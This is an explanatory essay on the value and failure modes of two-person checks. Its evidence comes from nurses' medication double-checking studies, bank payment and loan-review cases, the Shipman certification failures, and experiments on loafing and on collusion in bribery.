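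Bunn agreed that an organisation can't treat guards like spare machine parts, and added that a larger force might disappoint because managers may make tired guards work longer hours or hire new ones hastily, with weaker background checks. But he also thought that a larger force could make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay and fight if there were more of them. A traitor who could be disastrous in a force of five should also matter much less in a force of 20. A very small force may also have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks.

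The dispute is hard to settle because there are no public data on how strong these effects are. Sagan himself did not recommend against hiring more guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't show how much real guards shirk. Bunn proposed collecting data from mock attacks that use harmless weapons like those in laser tag, but he acknowledged that guards know when they are being tested and are then less likely to shirk. Laboratory experiments on loafing have the same problem, since participants know they are being studied.

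### Failures that had every required approval

Three people approved Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. In August 2020 the bank meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. To do this in the bank's software, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account by changing three settings. According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling, the contractor who entered the payment, the colleague who checked it and the Citibank manager who gave final approval all believed that changing one setting was enough. The bank sent nearly $900 million and discovered the mistake the next day.

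The error got through mainly because all three people misunderstood the software in the same way. The colleague who asked for final approval probably made it harder to catch by telling the manager that the principal was going to the internal account. Each reviewer could confirm that the first person had chosen the intended setting, but they needed to check whether that setting was correct. Reading the software's instructions, which listed all three settings, or checking the total about to leave the bank would have exposed the error. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Judge Furman let them keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in 2022.

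In April 2024 Citibank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times, which reported the case in February 2025, traced the error to a rarely used backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros. The employee making the entry had to delete them but did not. A second employee, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the credit went through. The bank reversed the credit some hours later, and no money left the bank.

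An unfamiliar screen explains the first employee's mistake better than the second's. Anyone who read the amount should have seen that it was impossible, since it was many times the value of the whole bank. The second employee may have approved the entry out of routine or trusted the first, but the published account doesn't establish which. The third employee worked from different evidence, the balances, which made the error obvious without anyone checking the original entry.

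The murders committed by Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, show how a dishonest first reviewer can exploit a second one. Before a cremation in Britain, a second doctor had to examine the body, question the doctor who had certified the death and sign a second form. Dame Janet Smith's public inquiry identified 215 patients whom Shipman had killed, usually by injecting an opiate. In her 2003 report on death certification, she found that the doctors who signed the second form generally accepted his account of the death. They rarely questioned relatives or carers, who could often have contradicted it, and a brief look at the body would not reveal the drug.

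Shipman gave the second doctor both his own conclusion and most of the evidence for it, so the check was biased towards his answer and relied on misleading information. Doctors were even less likely to challenge him because they respected him as an established colleague and the form was routine. But the same doctors could also notice a pattern across deaths that had each looked plausible alone. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, a doctor at a neighbouring practice whose partners often signed the second form for Shipman, told the coroner that his patients were dying at an alarming rate. The first police investigation found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest that September.

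### What blinding and feedback achieve

Blinding, or hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second, is the remedy for priming with the most direct support. It gave more accurate results in the rail-control experiment, and in the simulated chemical plant, loafing appeared only when the second person could see the first one's ratings. Cymek's letter search showed no clear benefit, with pairs finding 70% of the targets in the last quarter of the images when results were hidden and 67% when they were visible. Blinding also adds a lot of work if the second reviewer would otherwise have checked only the doubtful parts of a case, and someone has to settle the disagreements it reveals.

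People loaf less when they expect someone to assess their individual performance. In Cymek (2018), *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. When people sharing the job expected individual feedback, they did about as well as those working alone, which made having a second person worthwhile again. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, a similar experiment, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing. In both experiments, the expectation alone changed behaviour within a single session. Neither shows whether the improvement would last through months of routine approvals.

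An institution can give such feedback only if it knows which errors each reviewer missed. Planting errors makes this possible and also makes errors less rare. Airports already insert fake threats into baggage X-rays so that screeners see threats more often. Cymek suggests, but did not test, that trainees could practise as second inspectors behind someone who is good but makes some mistakes, so that they learn from experience that their work matters.

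Blinding and feedback might not have stopped the Revlon payment. If the three people had set up the transaction separately, each would probably have changed the same one setting. They needed different evidence, such as a trial run that showed how much money would leave the bank.

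## Double-checking medicines in hospitals

Nurses' checks of medicines are among the few two-person rules that researchers have watched in daily use. Before each dose at one children's hospital in Sydney, the second nurse had to verify the doctor's order, the right dose for the child's weight, the time of the last dose, the drug and any fluid mixed with it, the calculation, the amount in the syringe and the child's identity. The nurses were not to tell each other anything about the drug, but they had to check in each other's presence, which makes it hard to hide their answers from each other.

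Hospitals differ widely in which drugs they require a second nurse to check. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) compared the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All required a second check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids. About 78% required one for every medicine given to a child, 77% for intravenous drugs and 59% for chemotherapy or similarly toxic drugs. Although 63% of the policies said the check must be independent, only 26% gave any further detail on how to do it or why independence matters. The second check on controlled drugs is also meant to deter theft, and a study of medication errors can't show whether it does.

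Halligan and colleagues suspect that the lists grew as hospitals responded to their own accidents. A hospital might, for instance, add intravenous fluids after a mistake with one. Double-checking itself is older. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) traces it to American hospitals in the 1960s, which borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering.

### What nurses did on the wards in Sydney

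In 2016 Westbrook's team followed 298 nurses on nine wards of the Sydney hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Observers noted each drug and dose, and whether the second check was independent, primed, incomplete or missing. A reviewer then compared each dose with the child's chart, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, counted as an error. This broad definition helps explain the high error rates in the table.

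| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that two nurses fully checked | 3,332 | 416 |
| Doses that they checked independently | 36 | 7 |
| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

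The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without a double check, after adjusting for 13 features of the patient, the nurse and the circumstances. A ratio below 1 means an error was less likely with the check. The team found no significant link between double-checking and the number or potential severity of errors when the hospital required a second nurse. When the check was optional, doses that two nurses had checked were less likely to contain an error, and the errors were less serious.

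Nurses usually involved a colleague as instructed, but the two rarely checked independently. Of the doses that required a second check, 92.5% got a primed one and only 1.0% an independent one. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about independent checks. The policy explained these checks step by step and included a flow chart, so vague wording was probably not why nurses skipped them, though some nurses may never have read the policy.

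Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, not counting the time spent looking for that nurse. At about 1,800 doses a day, the hospital spent roughly 133 nurse-hours a day on second checks, costing about A$2.7 million a year. Westbrook cites the same study for an estimate of about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year, but for a hospital giving more than 3,000 doses a day. The team based the original estimate on 803 timed checks and offered it only as a broad indication.

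### Why the optional checks may have looked better

The Sydney data don't establish that double-checking works when nurses choose it and fails when a rule requires it. Double-checking was optional for drugs such as skin creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics, which rarely need a difficult calculation. Wrong doses accounted for most of the difference between double and single checks of these drugs, with 17 per 100 doses after a double check and 29 after a single one. A second check may be better at catching these wrong doses than the mistakes nurses make with intravenous drugs.

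Nurses also chose which doses to double-check when the check was optional. They asked for a second check more often if it was evening, if they were not multitasking, or if they had less than two years' experience. A nurse who has time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose carefully, and would then make fewer errors even if the colleague did nothing. The team adjusted for multitasking and experience, but not for how careful the nurse was being at the time.

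The comparison for required checks has a different weakness, which is that only 231 of the 3,563 doses lacked a full double check. The estimate of what happens without one therefore depends on a small and unusual group. Nurses may have skipped the check because the dose was simple or because the ward was chaotic. The confidence interval runs from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds, so the data are compatible with a worthwhile benefit.

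The two results are not clearly different either. Their intervals overlap for most of their length, and a rough test on the published figures gives about a 30% probability that a gap this large would arise by chance. Priming can't explain the gap, because nearly all the optional checks were primed too. To find out whether a requirement works better than discretion, researchers would have to assign similar wards to one or the other and count the errors in both.

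### What two nurses catch when they check independently

Since independent checks hardly ever happen on wards, Westbrook's team studied them in a simulation, published in March 2026. They paired 82 nurses from two children's hospitals for 41 two-hour sessions. Each pair prepared some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors in the sets, giving the nurses 640 chances to detect one across 1,160 doses.

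Nurses detected 77.7% of the errors with independent double checks and 66.3% with single checks. After adjustment, the improvement was 11% (confidence interval 1% to 21%). If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, both would miss only 11.4% of errors (0.337 × 0.337), so together they would catch 88.6%. The actual gain from adding a second nurse was about half what this calculation predicts. The table repeats the calculation by nurses' experience, assuming that both nurses in a pair are equally good.

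| Nurses | Single check | Expected from two if misses were independent | Observed with double checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |

Nearly all of the shortfall comes from nurses with less than five years' experience, who did not measurably benefit from having a colleague check too. More experienced nurses came within four percentage points of the figure for full independence, which is within the trial's margin of error.

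Social loafing is part of the explanation. The less experienced nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they checked first of two. If they caught 73% alone, they would have caught about 58% as first checkers. The second nurse's catches raised the total to 67%, which made up only part of the difference. A relaxed first reviewer had a similar effect in the payments example.

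Some of the gap would probably remain even if everyone worked equally hard. Every nurse may find a wrong calculation harder to spot than a wrong label, so the errors the first nurse misses are disproportionately the hard ones. If we assume the first nurse in the trial performed as well as a nurse checking alone, the second nurse missed about 66% of the remaining errors. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence gives 67%. The match is partly luck, since it combines the effects of loafing and shared difficulty, but it suggests that it would be a serious mistake to plan on full independence even when the nurses do not confer.

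The difference by experience comes from a secondary analysis with few nurses in each group, so another trial might not reproduce it. The junior nurses also did better alone than their seniors, which is odd. Everyone knew they were in a simulation, and errors were much more common in it than dangerous errors are on a ward, so the detection rates may not apply to an ordinary shift.

In the trial, independent double checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly considered such checks impractical on a busy ward. She also writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. This figure appears to describe each nurse's individual performance, because the pairs detected more errors overall than single checkers did.

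An earlier simulation found a larger benefit. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of American emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient with sepsis. All of the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the single-checking pairs. Only 33% of the double-checking pairs noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 9% of the single-checking pairs. Nurses could notice the wrong vial by reading its label, but they had to redo a calculation to notice the wrong dose. In some pairs, the second nurse made matters worse by hurrying the first or reassuring them when they were right to worry.

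In a 1992 study on a geriatric ward, Kruse and colleagues also reported fewer errors when two nurses checked. They estimated that single checks would save 17 nurse-hours per 1,000 doses, while the Sydney figure works out at 107 hours per 1,000 checks. Children's doses take more work to calculate and prepare, which may explain some of the difference.

### Hospitals that stopped requiring a second nurse

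Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021), in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety*, describe how their children's hospital in Michigan abandoned the independent double-check rule in its intensive care unit. Over five years, staff had run at least four projects to make nurses follow the rule, with no appreciable change in the error rate. After another medication error in 2019, a team that included a human factors specialist timed the process. Nurses took between 2 and 32 minutes to find a colleague, with an average of 7.5. Meanwhile, the patient waited and the nurse's computer stayed locked on the sign-off screen.

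The unit then made single checks standard for most of the drugs on its list. It kept double checks for chemotherapy, intravenous nutrition and lipids, and left out heart patients, who were in another part of the hospital. Nurses could still ask a colleague whenever they were unsure. In the first year, the error rate for the listed drugs fell from 1.21% to 0.78%. A fuller analysis in 2024 covered 37,968 doses and 4,417 children over 40 months, and found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay. A double check took 9.7 minutes on average, and a single check took 1.94 minutes.

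This is the closest anyone has come to testing the removal of a requirement limited to dangerous drugs, and the result is reassuring, but the evidence has gaps. The analysis counted errors that staff noticed and reported. Removing the second nurse leaves one less person to notice errors, so reports could stay level while errors rose. Death rates can't settle the matter, since children in intensive care die for many other reasons. The unit also compared different periods, and other things may have changed between them.

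Technology may have made the second nurse less necessary in the Michigan unit. *Double Checks Don't Do It Again* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2024), a commentary on the Michigan results, suggests that computers were probably already calculating the doses and that barcode scanners were confirming the drug and the patient. It adds that locking the computer could have caused errors. If so, the unit replaced a badly designed double check, and a better one might have done more good.

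An outpatient cancer centre in Singapore went further than Michigan by dropping the requirement in oncology itself. Staff had come to treat the check as a ritual, and an attempt to make it independent had failed. The centre recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. These numbers are small and again come from incident reports, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the change.

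### Whether hospitals should end the requirement

Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. Nurses could use the time saved to watch for patients who are deteriorating, or to give pain relief and antibiotics sooner. Nurses have far more education than they did in the 1960s, and electronic records and barcode scanners now catch many of the errors that led hospitals to introduce the check. She estimates that double-checking costs Australian hospitals about A$5 million a day. A coalition of children's hospitals, policymakers and others is working with her to end the requirement.

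The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient safety organisation, defends double checks for a short list of drugs and tasks. Its 2019 guidance, *Independent Double Checks*, gives intravenous opioids, insulin, heparin and chemotherapy as examples of drugs that might qualify, but advises against requiring a second check for every high-risk drug or every child. A hospital should first decide which error it wants to catch. Barcode scanning is more reliable for confirming the patient and the drug, but a second nurse may be the best way to catch a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a line connected to the wrong port.

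So neither side defends the policy that Westbrook's team studied in Sydney, which covered almost every medicine on the wards. ISMP also wouldn't support the rule at 78% of English trusts that two people must check every medicine given to a child. The two sides disagree about whether a hospital should keep any list of medicines for double-checking, and the evidence on that question is much thinner.

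ISMP has overstated the evidence for independent double checks. In its guidance, it says they can detect up to 95% of errors, enough to reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The two studies with that result covered pharmacy work such as dispensing, which has little in common with two nurses checking a syringe between interruptions. Other studies cited in the same guidance found much lower detection rates. In one simulation, a second nurse using a general checklist caught only 15% of errors involving the wrong patient, compared with 80% when the checklist specifically prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. ISMP's calculation also ignores social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort when they share a task.

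The two sides also read the older research differently. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They rated three studies as good. By their summary, one of these found a significant benefit, one found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses did the check. Westbrook co-wrote this review and led both the Sydney study and the 2026 trial, so much of the recent evidence against the requirement comes from one research group.

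ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, a reply from September 2019, objects that both of the good studies that measured errors favoured double checks. One was the American simulation with the wrong vial, and the other was a Finnish study of 1,058 observed doses, in which the odds of an error were less than half as high with double-checking. ISMP has a point, since Westbrook's own paper on the Sydney study describes results in both that favour double-checking. The reply adds that all seven studies that compared errors found fewer with a double check. If double checks made no difference, all seven would favour them by chance only once in 128 times. But several of the studies relied on staff reporting their own errors, and a shared bias could push all the results the same way.

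ISMP's more important objection is that only two of the 13 studies looked at double checks limited to the most dangerous drugs. An average over all medicines can hide a benefit for a few of them. The reviewers doubted that double checks prevent much harm, because few medication errors hurt anyone. That is a fair argument against double-checking low-risk medicines such as vitamins, but it is weaker for a drug that can kill in overdose.

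Whether a second check is worth the money depends heavily on the drug. For a rough estimate, suppose one dose in 100 contains a serious error, and a second nurse raises the detection rate by 11.4 percentage points, as in the 2026 trial. The second check then stops about one serious error per 880 doses. That takes about 94 nurse-hours and A$5,200, at 6.4 minutes a check and the Sydney hospital's labour costs. This would be cheap for a drug whose errors often kill or disable. If only one dose in 1,000 contained a serious error, stopping each one would cost about A$52,000, not counting delays to other patients. The estimate also assumes that nurses check independently, which in practice they almost never do.

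A scanner can't replace every second check. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin when the patient needed 10. The barcode system confirmed that the drug, dose and patient matched the order. The nurse gave the insulin, then had second thoughts, tested the patient's blood and treated the dangerously low sugar level in time. A second nurse who only compared the syringe with the order would have approved it too. ISMP therefore asks checkers to consider whether the dose makes sense for the patient. It also warns that a colleague is much more likely to catch a slip such as an arithmetic error than a mistake caused by a confusing label, which can mislead both people.

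If nurses decide when to get a second check, those who would benefit most may seldom ask for one. In Sydney, the least experienced nurses asked for optional checks most often. In the 2026 trial, independent checks had no measurable benefit for nurses early in their careers but a large benefit for experienced nurses. If that result holds up, many second checks would go to the nurses who benefit least under a discretionary rule. Experienced nurses may still be right that most of their doses don't need a second check, but someone would have to show that they can tell which doses do.

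### The British programme to test single checks

Halligan, Baxter and colleagues describe a five-year British project, begun in January 2025, that aims to test more directly whether reducing double checks saves money without increasing harm to patients. In the trial planned for the last stage, groups of wards will switch to single checks at different times, so that wards that have not yet switched can serve as a comparison.

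The researchers are first testing whether such a trial is practical. Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026), in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, plan to introduce single checks in six hospital services at three English trusts and observe between 360 and 1,080 doses, before and after the change. The software will no longer require a second signature for the drugs concerned. Newly qualified and temporary staff will be encouraged to use a "supported single check", in which a nurse prepares the dose alone but discusses a difficult part, such as a complex calculation, with a colleague. Cancer wards are excluded because they have their own procedures.

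The programme will also ask nurses what they think of single checks, but a favourable answer won't show that single checks are safe, because part of the intervention is to persuade staff of the disadvantages of double-checking. In Michigan, nurses' support for single checks rose from 58% to 91% after a briefing on them, before the unit had changed anything. Some nurses also have reason to be nervous about checking alone. Halligan and colleagues note that nurses from ethnic minorities face more disciplinary action after incidents, and that newly qualified and internationally trained nurses may be more anxious about the change.

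The final trial will need to show that single checks are not worse than double checks by more than a set margin, which Fylan and colleagues have yet to choose. Its main outcome will be whether each dose contains an error of any kind. Fatal errors are rare, so they could increase greatly while the total error rate stayed within a small margin. A trial large enough to detect such an increase would probably need far more doses than observers could watch.

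## The second approver's incentives: opposition and collusion

Two nurses who check a dose both want the patient to get the right drug. In a bank, the person who proposes a loan may earn more if it goes ahead, while the person who approves it takes the blame if the borrower stops paying. The approver therefore has a reason to look for problems the proposer would rather ignore. But when both people profit from a bad decision, they may collude to make it.

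### Why opposed aims can help

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why institutions so often have two people argue opposite sides instead of asking one person to examine both. Criminal courts, for example, use a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. In the paper's model, an employer can't see how hard anyone looks for evidence, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

In a simplified version, a bank wants to know the best reason for granting a loan and the best reason for refusing it. Searching for either one takes effort worth K and succeeds with probability x. If only one reason turns up, the bank follows it. If both or neither turn up, the bank postpones the decision.

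Suppose the bank hires one investigator and pays a bonus w for any clear decision. Searching on one side earns the bonus with probability x. Searching on both sides earns it with probability 2x(1−x), because the bonus disappears if both reasons turn up. The second search is worth the extra effort only if

x(1−2x)·w ≥ K

If x is one half or more, no bonus is large enough. An investigator who has found a good reason to grant the loan can only lose money by finding a good reason to refuse it.

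Suppose the bank hires two people and pays one a bonus when it grants the loan and the other a bonus when it refuses. If both search, each earns the bonus with probability x(1−x), so searching pays if x(1−x)·w ≥ K. A large enough bonus meets this condition for any x between 0 and 1. Hiring two advocates is also cheaper. With x at 0.4, the single investigator costs the bank 6K on average, while the two advocates together cost 2K, which just covers their effort.

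Each advocate has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the arrangement depends on both having access to the facts. The model also has a neutral decision-maker, whereas under a two-person rule one of the opponents decides. A reviewer who suffers for every bad loan but gains nothing from a good one will tend to refuse too many loans.

### Mortgage applications at a European bank

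Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied a bank with this kind of conflict, using 76,372 mortgage applications from February 2008 to September 2011. The bank paid loan officers by how much they lent. Risk managers received a fixed salary, and the bank blamed them if too many borrowers defaulted. They also had an unwritten commitment to accept a certain share of applications, which discouraged them from refusing everything. They accepted about 80% of the applications they reviewed.

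Risk managers worked in one city and never spoke to borrowers. They read the same documents as the loan officer, asked questions by phone or email, and usually decided within a day or two. One applicant had entered the rental income from a flat twice, without deducting utilities and heating. The risk manager corrected the income and refused the loan. In another case, a young couple with no savings and fixed-term jobs wanted to borrow €500,000. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw strong degrees and internships at well-known firms, and approved the loan.

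Software selected the applications that needed this review. It rated each one from 1 (best) to 12 and calculated the loan as a percentage of the property's value. Until April 2009, only loans above 100% of the value needed a risk manager's approval. (Such loans existed because the bank also financed taxes and brokers' fees.) In May 2009, the bank extended the requirement to applications rated 6 to 8 with loans of 90% to 100%, and those rated 8 with loans of 72% to 90%. The table shows how many borrowers in the 90% to 100% band defaulted within two years.

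| Rating | Defaults, February 2008 to April 2009 | Defaults, May 2009 to September 2011 | Risk manager's approval needed from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.7% | 0.4% | No |
| 3–4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | No |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Berg analysed these loans in two ways. One, a difference-in-differences analysis, compared the change in defaults among the newly reviewed loans with the change among the others. Defaults fell in all groups as the economy improved, including by 53% among loans rated 5, which still needed no review. If defaults among loans rated 6 had fallen by the same proportion, 6.6% of those loans would have defaulted. The actual rate was about 60% below that. Berg's full regression, which covers every affected group, also gives a reduction of about 60% in the odds of default, and the published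 statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%.

This method assumes that the two groups would have kept improving in parallel without the new rule. They had moved in parallel before May 2009, and the extra fall was sudden. But another change that month that affected only riskier borrowers could still explain the extra fall.

The other method, a regression discontinuity design, avoids that problem by comparing loans from the same period on either side of the threshold. Borrowers rated 6 should default more often than those rated 5. They did before May 2009, but afterwards they defaulted less often. Allowing for the trend in ratings on each side, Berg estimates that review reduced the odds of default by about two thirds, with a wide confidence interval of roughly 20% to 85%. Bank staff told him that they did not use the threshold for anything else, such as setting interest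 rates. Loan officers could change an entry to avoid review, but using their original entries reduced the estimated effect only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The finding that review reduced defaults is strong because the two methods have different weaknesses and agree fairly closely. The journal version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), again puts the reduction at more than half.

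The explanation is less certain. Berg attributes the result to opposed incentives. If risk managers were merely more experienced, the effect should have been larger for inexperienced loan officers, but it wasn't. Nor was it larger for existing customers, whom loan officers might have favoured to keep them happy. However, the bank never tried a second reviewer who, like the loan officers, was paid by volume. Risk managers spend their days looking for risky loans, and that practice might make them good at it whatever their pay. Adding a specialist with opposed incentives worked, but the study can't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the specialism.

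### Refusing bad loans and discouraging bad proposals

A risk manager can reduce defaults by refusing bad applications. The prospect of review can also discourage loan officers from proposing them. Berg's data don't show how much each effect contributed.

Suppose 5% of borrowers would have defaulted without review, 2.5% of accepted borrowers did default, and refusals alone explain the difference. If risk managers refused one application in five, 15% of the refused borrowers would have defaulted. Berg gives the same rough figures. The refused group would then have contained 60% of all future defaulters, an impressive result for risk managers who only read the files.

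The task would be easier if loan officers had been discouraged from proposing some of the worst loans. If only 4% of the remaining applicants would have defaulted, the same result would require a default rate of 10% among those refused. In slides for a May 2014 talk, Berg leaned towards this explanation. He compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else and rarely defeated a candidate, but Berg thought his presence was enough to keep the process honest. He marked the supporting evidence from the bank as work in progress.

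A low refusal rate doesn't show whether an institution's second approvals are worth keeping. A second reviewer who seldom refuses anything may be approving cases unread, or may have taught the first reviewer to send only good ones. To measure what refusals achieve, the institution would have to stop second reviews for some randomly chosen cases without warning anyone which. To measure how much second review discourages bad submissions, it would have to tell the first reviewers beforehand that nobody will check.

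Even if 15% of the refused borrowers would have defaulted within two years, the other 85% would have kept up their payments for at least that long, so the bank would have turned away nearly six of these paying borrowers for each default it avoided. Refusing them all can still be profitable. A default rate of 15% over two years is about 7.5% a year, and the bank expected to lose about 31% of the loan on each default in the reviewed group. The expected loss is therefore about 2.3% of the money lent each year, compared with a profit margin of about 1%. This calculation leaves out the loss to families who could have afforded the house but can't get a loan from another bank.

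### Whether to change the first reviewer's pay instead

In *Session on “Risk Management”*, his discussant slides on Berg's paper, DeYoung asked why the bank didn't simply change how it paid loan officers. He answered that paying for volume probably solves a real problem, since retail lending depends on selling. A bank can let one group concentrate on finding customers and pay another to weed out the mistakes.

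There is evidence that paying loan officers for volume causes some of the defaults that risk managers then have to prevent. In *Do loan officers' incentives lead to lax lending standards*, Agarwal and Ben-David found that defaults rose by 28% when a US bank paid this way, and that the additional loans lost money. A bank that pays for volume and then hires risk managers is therefore paying partly to undo its own incentives, though it may still gain overall if it attracts enough good customers.

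DeYoung also doubted how widely the result applies, because the bank extended the reviews during a downturn, when defaults were very high. It could have introduced them in the preceding boom if it had thought them worthwhile then. A boom makes bad loans rarer and good ones easier to lose to a competitor, and under the earlier cost condition both changes weaken the case for a second approval. DeYoung wanted to know, too, what happened to the bank's earnings, growth and mix of loans, and whether more loan officers left. Berg's estimate of the profit on refused loans answers only a small part of this.

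### Inflated assessments

Loan officers who expect their ratings to be checked can respond by overstating their case. *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses by 580 loan officers at six Swiss banks. All six banks used the same software, which rated each firm from 1 (worst) to 8 based on its accounts and the loan officer's answers to seven questions on matters such as management quality. The loan officer could override the rating by filing a written reason. About 77% of ratings then needed approval from a credit officer, whose pay did not depend on how much the bank lent.

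When a credit officer had to approve the rating, loan officers proposed ratings 0.2 of a notch higher on average, equivalent to raising one rating in five by a full notch. Credit officers lowered the ratings they reviewed by an average of 0.12 of a notch, offsetting a little over half of the inflation. But they targeted these corrections poorly, reversing only about one in eight of the inflated notches, mainly where the loan officer had overridden the software. They mostly let through generous answers to the seven questions, and experienced loan officers relied on those more.

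If a credit officer expects inflated ratings and marks down every proposal a little, a loan officer who rates a client accurately ends up with a rating that is too low, and so has a reason to inflate. Both officers can then work hard without making the final rating more accurate. Brown and colleagues found no sign that approval made the ratings more informative.

Loan officers were no more likely to leave a question at "average" or accept the software's rating when someone else would have the final say. They exercised just as much judgement, but used it to argue for the client.

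The evidence for inflation comes largely from comparing different banks, which may differ in other ways. Only one of the six banks had many ratings both with and without approval. At that bank the gap was 0.16 of a notch, but it shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the loan officers' experience. Loan officers may also be too cautious when they alone are responsible, and the higher ratings may be more accurate.

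Berg reaches a different conclusion from Brown's team partly because the reviewers they studied had different evidence. A risk manager can find double-counted rent in a mortgage file, but a credit officer who has never met a firm's managers has little basis for disputing a claim that they are above average. Opposed aims give a reviewer a reason to object, but the reviewer also needs facts that the first person doesn't control.

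### A second opinion that does not bind

Doctors who advise each other usually have similar training and incentives. Althabe, Belizan and colleagues (2004), in *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections*, tested whether a compulsory consultation between such colleagues would still prevent unnecessary operations. They paired similar hospitals in five Latin American countries and randomly assigned one of each pair to the new policy. In those hospitals, a doctor who intended to perform a caesarean first had to consult a colleague with equal or higher qualifications, but kept the final decision.

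The trial covered about 149,000 deliveries at 34 hospitals. The policy reduced the caesarean rate by 7.3% relative to the comparison hospitals, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 14.5%. Most of the reduction was in operations that doctors decided on during labour, and the policy could prevent 22 of these per 1,000 deliveries. The policy did not measurably harm mothers or babies, so there was no sign that second opinions stopped operations that women needed.

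Whether this benefit justifies a requirement depends on the burden of the consultations. Porter and Bhattacharya (2004) called the benefit "marginal" in the subtitle of *Preventing unnecessary caesarean sections*, a commentary published with the trial. Avoiding one operation for every 45 deliveries could still save a busy hospital hundreds of operations a year. But the consultations take doctors' time, and a second doctor may not be available. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Second opinions reduce CS rate slightly* reports that 87% of those surveyed thought the policy feasible in public hospitals, but only 41% thought it feasible in private ones.

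The bank's reviews may have worked better because risk managers had opposed aims, or because they had the power to refuse, whereas the consulted doctors could only advise. Obstetricians may also agree with each other about most caesareans, in which case even a binding second opinion would change little. A trial that gave some hospitals binding second opinions and others advisory ones would help to separate these explanations.

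### Pairs who share a bribe

Conflict between reviewers protects against mistakes and self-serving proposals. But two reviewers can fail to prevent misuse if they share an interest in it, as in Schikora's experiment, where pairs of officials were more corrupt than single officials.

Schikora's 192 participants played a ten-round game with the same partners throughout. A player acting as a firm could offer a bribe of up to 12 units, which was worth three times as much to the official. The official could reject it, or accept it and then decide whether to return the favour. Returning it cost the official 4 units, gave the firm 16 and took 24 from the public. Schikora used either other participants or a donation to Doctors without Borders to represent the public.

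In the versions with two officials, each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. Either could then veto the deal. The veto should have made corruption rarer, since a bribe required both officials to agree.

| Officials | Rounds that ended in a corrupt deal | Rounds in which both officials chose corruption before any discussion | Initial disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal |
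|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | – | – |
| Two, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 24% | 73% |
| Two, sharing the bribe | 42% | 22% | 53% |

Pairs were more corrupt than single officials almost entirely because honest officials changed their minds. If every initial disagreement had ended in a veto, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials. In the chats, 56% of the statements were about how to make more money from the firm, while about 12% mentioned the harm to others. When one official raised the harm, the other usually argued for cooperating with the firm.

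Pairs also refused small bribes more often than single officials did and rewarded large ones more often, which encouraged the firm to pay more. Schikora concludes that pairs were more corrupt because they were better at working out how to profit.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested a rule that two people had to agree before paying a bribe. The rule made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when play was repeated. This result doesn't directly contradict Schikora's, because requiring two signatures on a company's payments is a different problem from requiring two officials to grant a permit.

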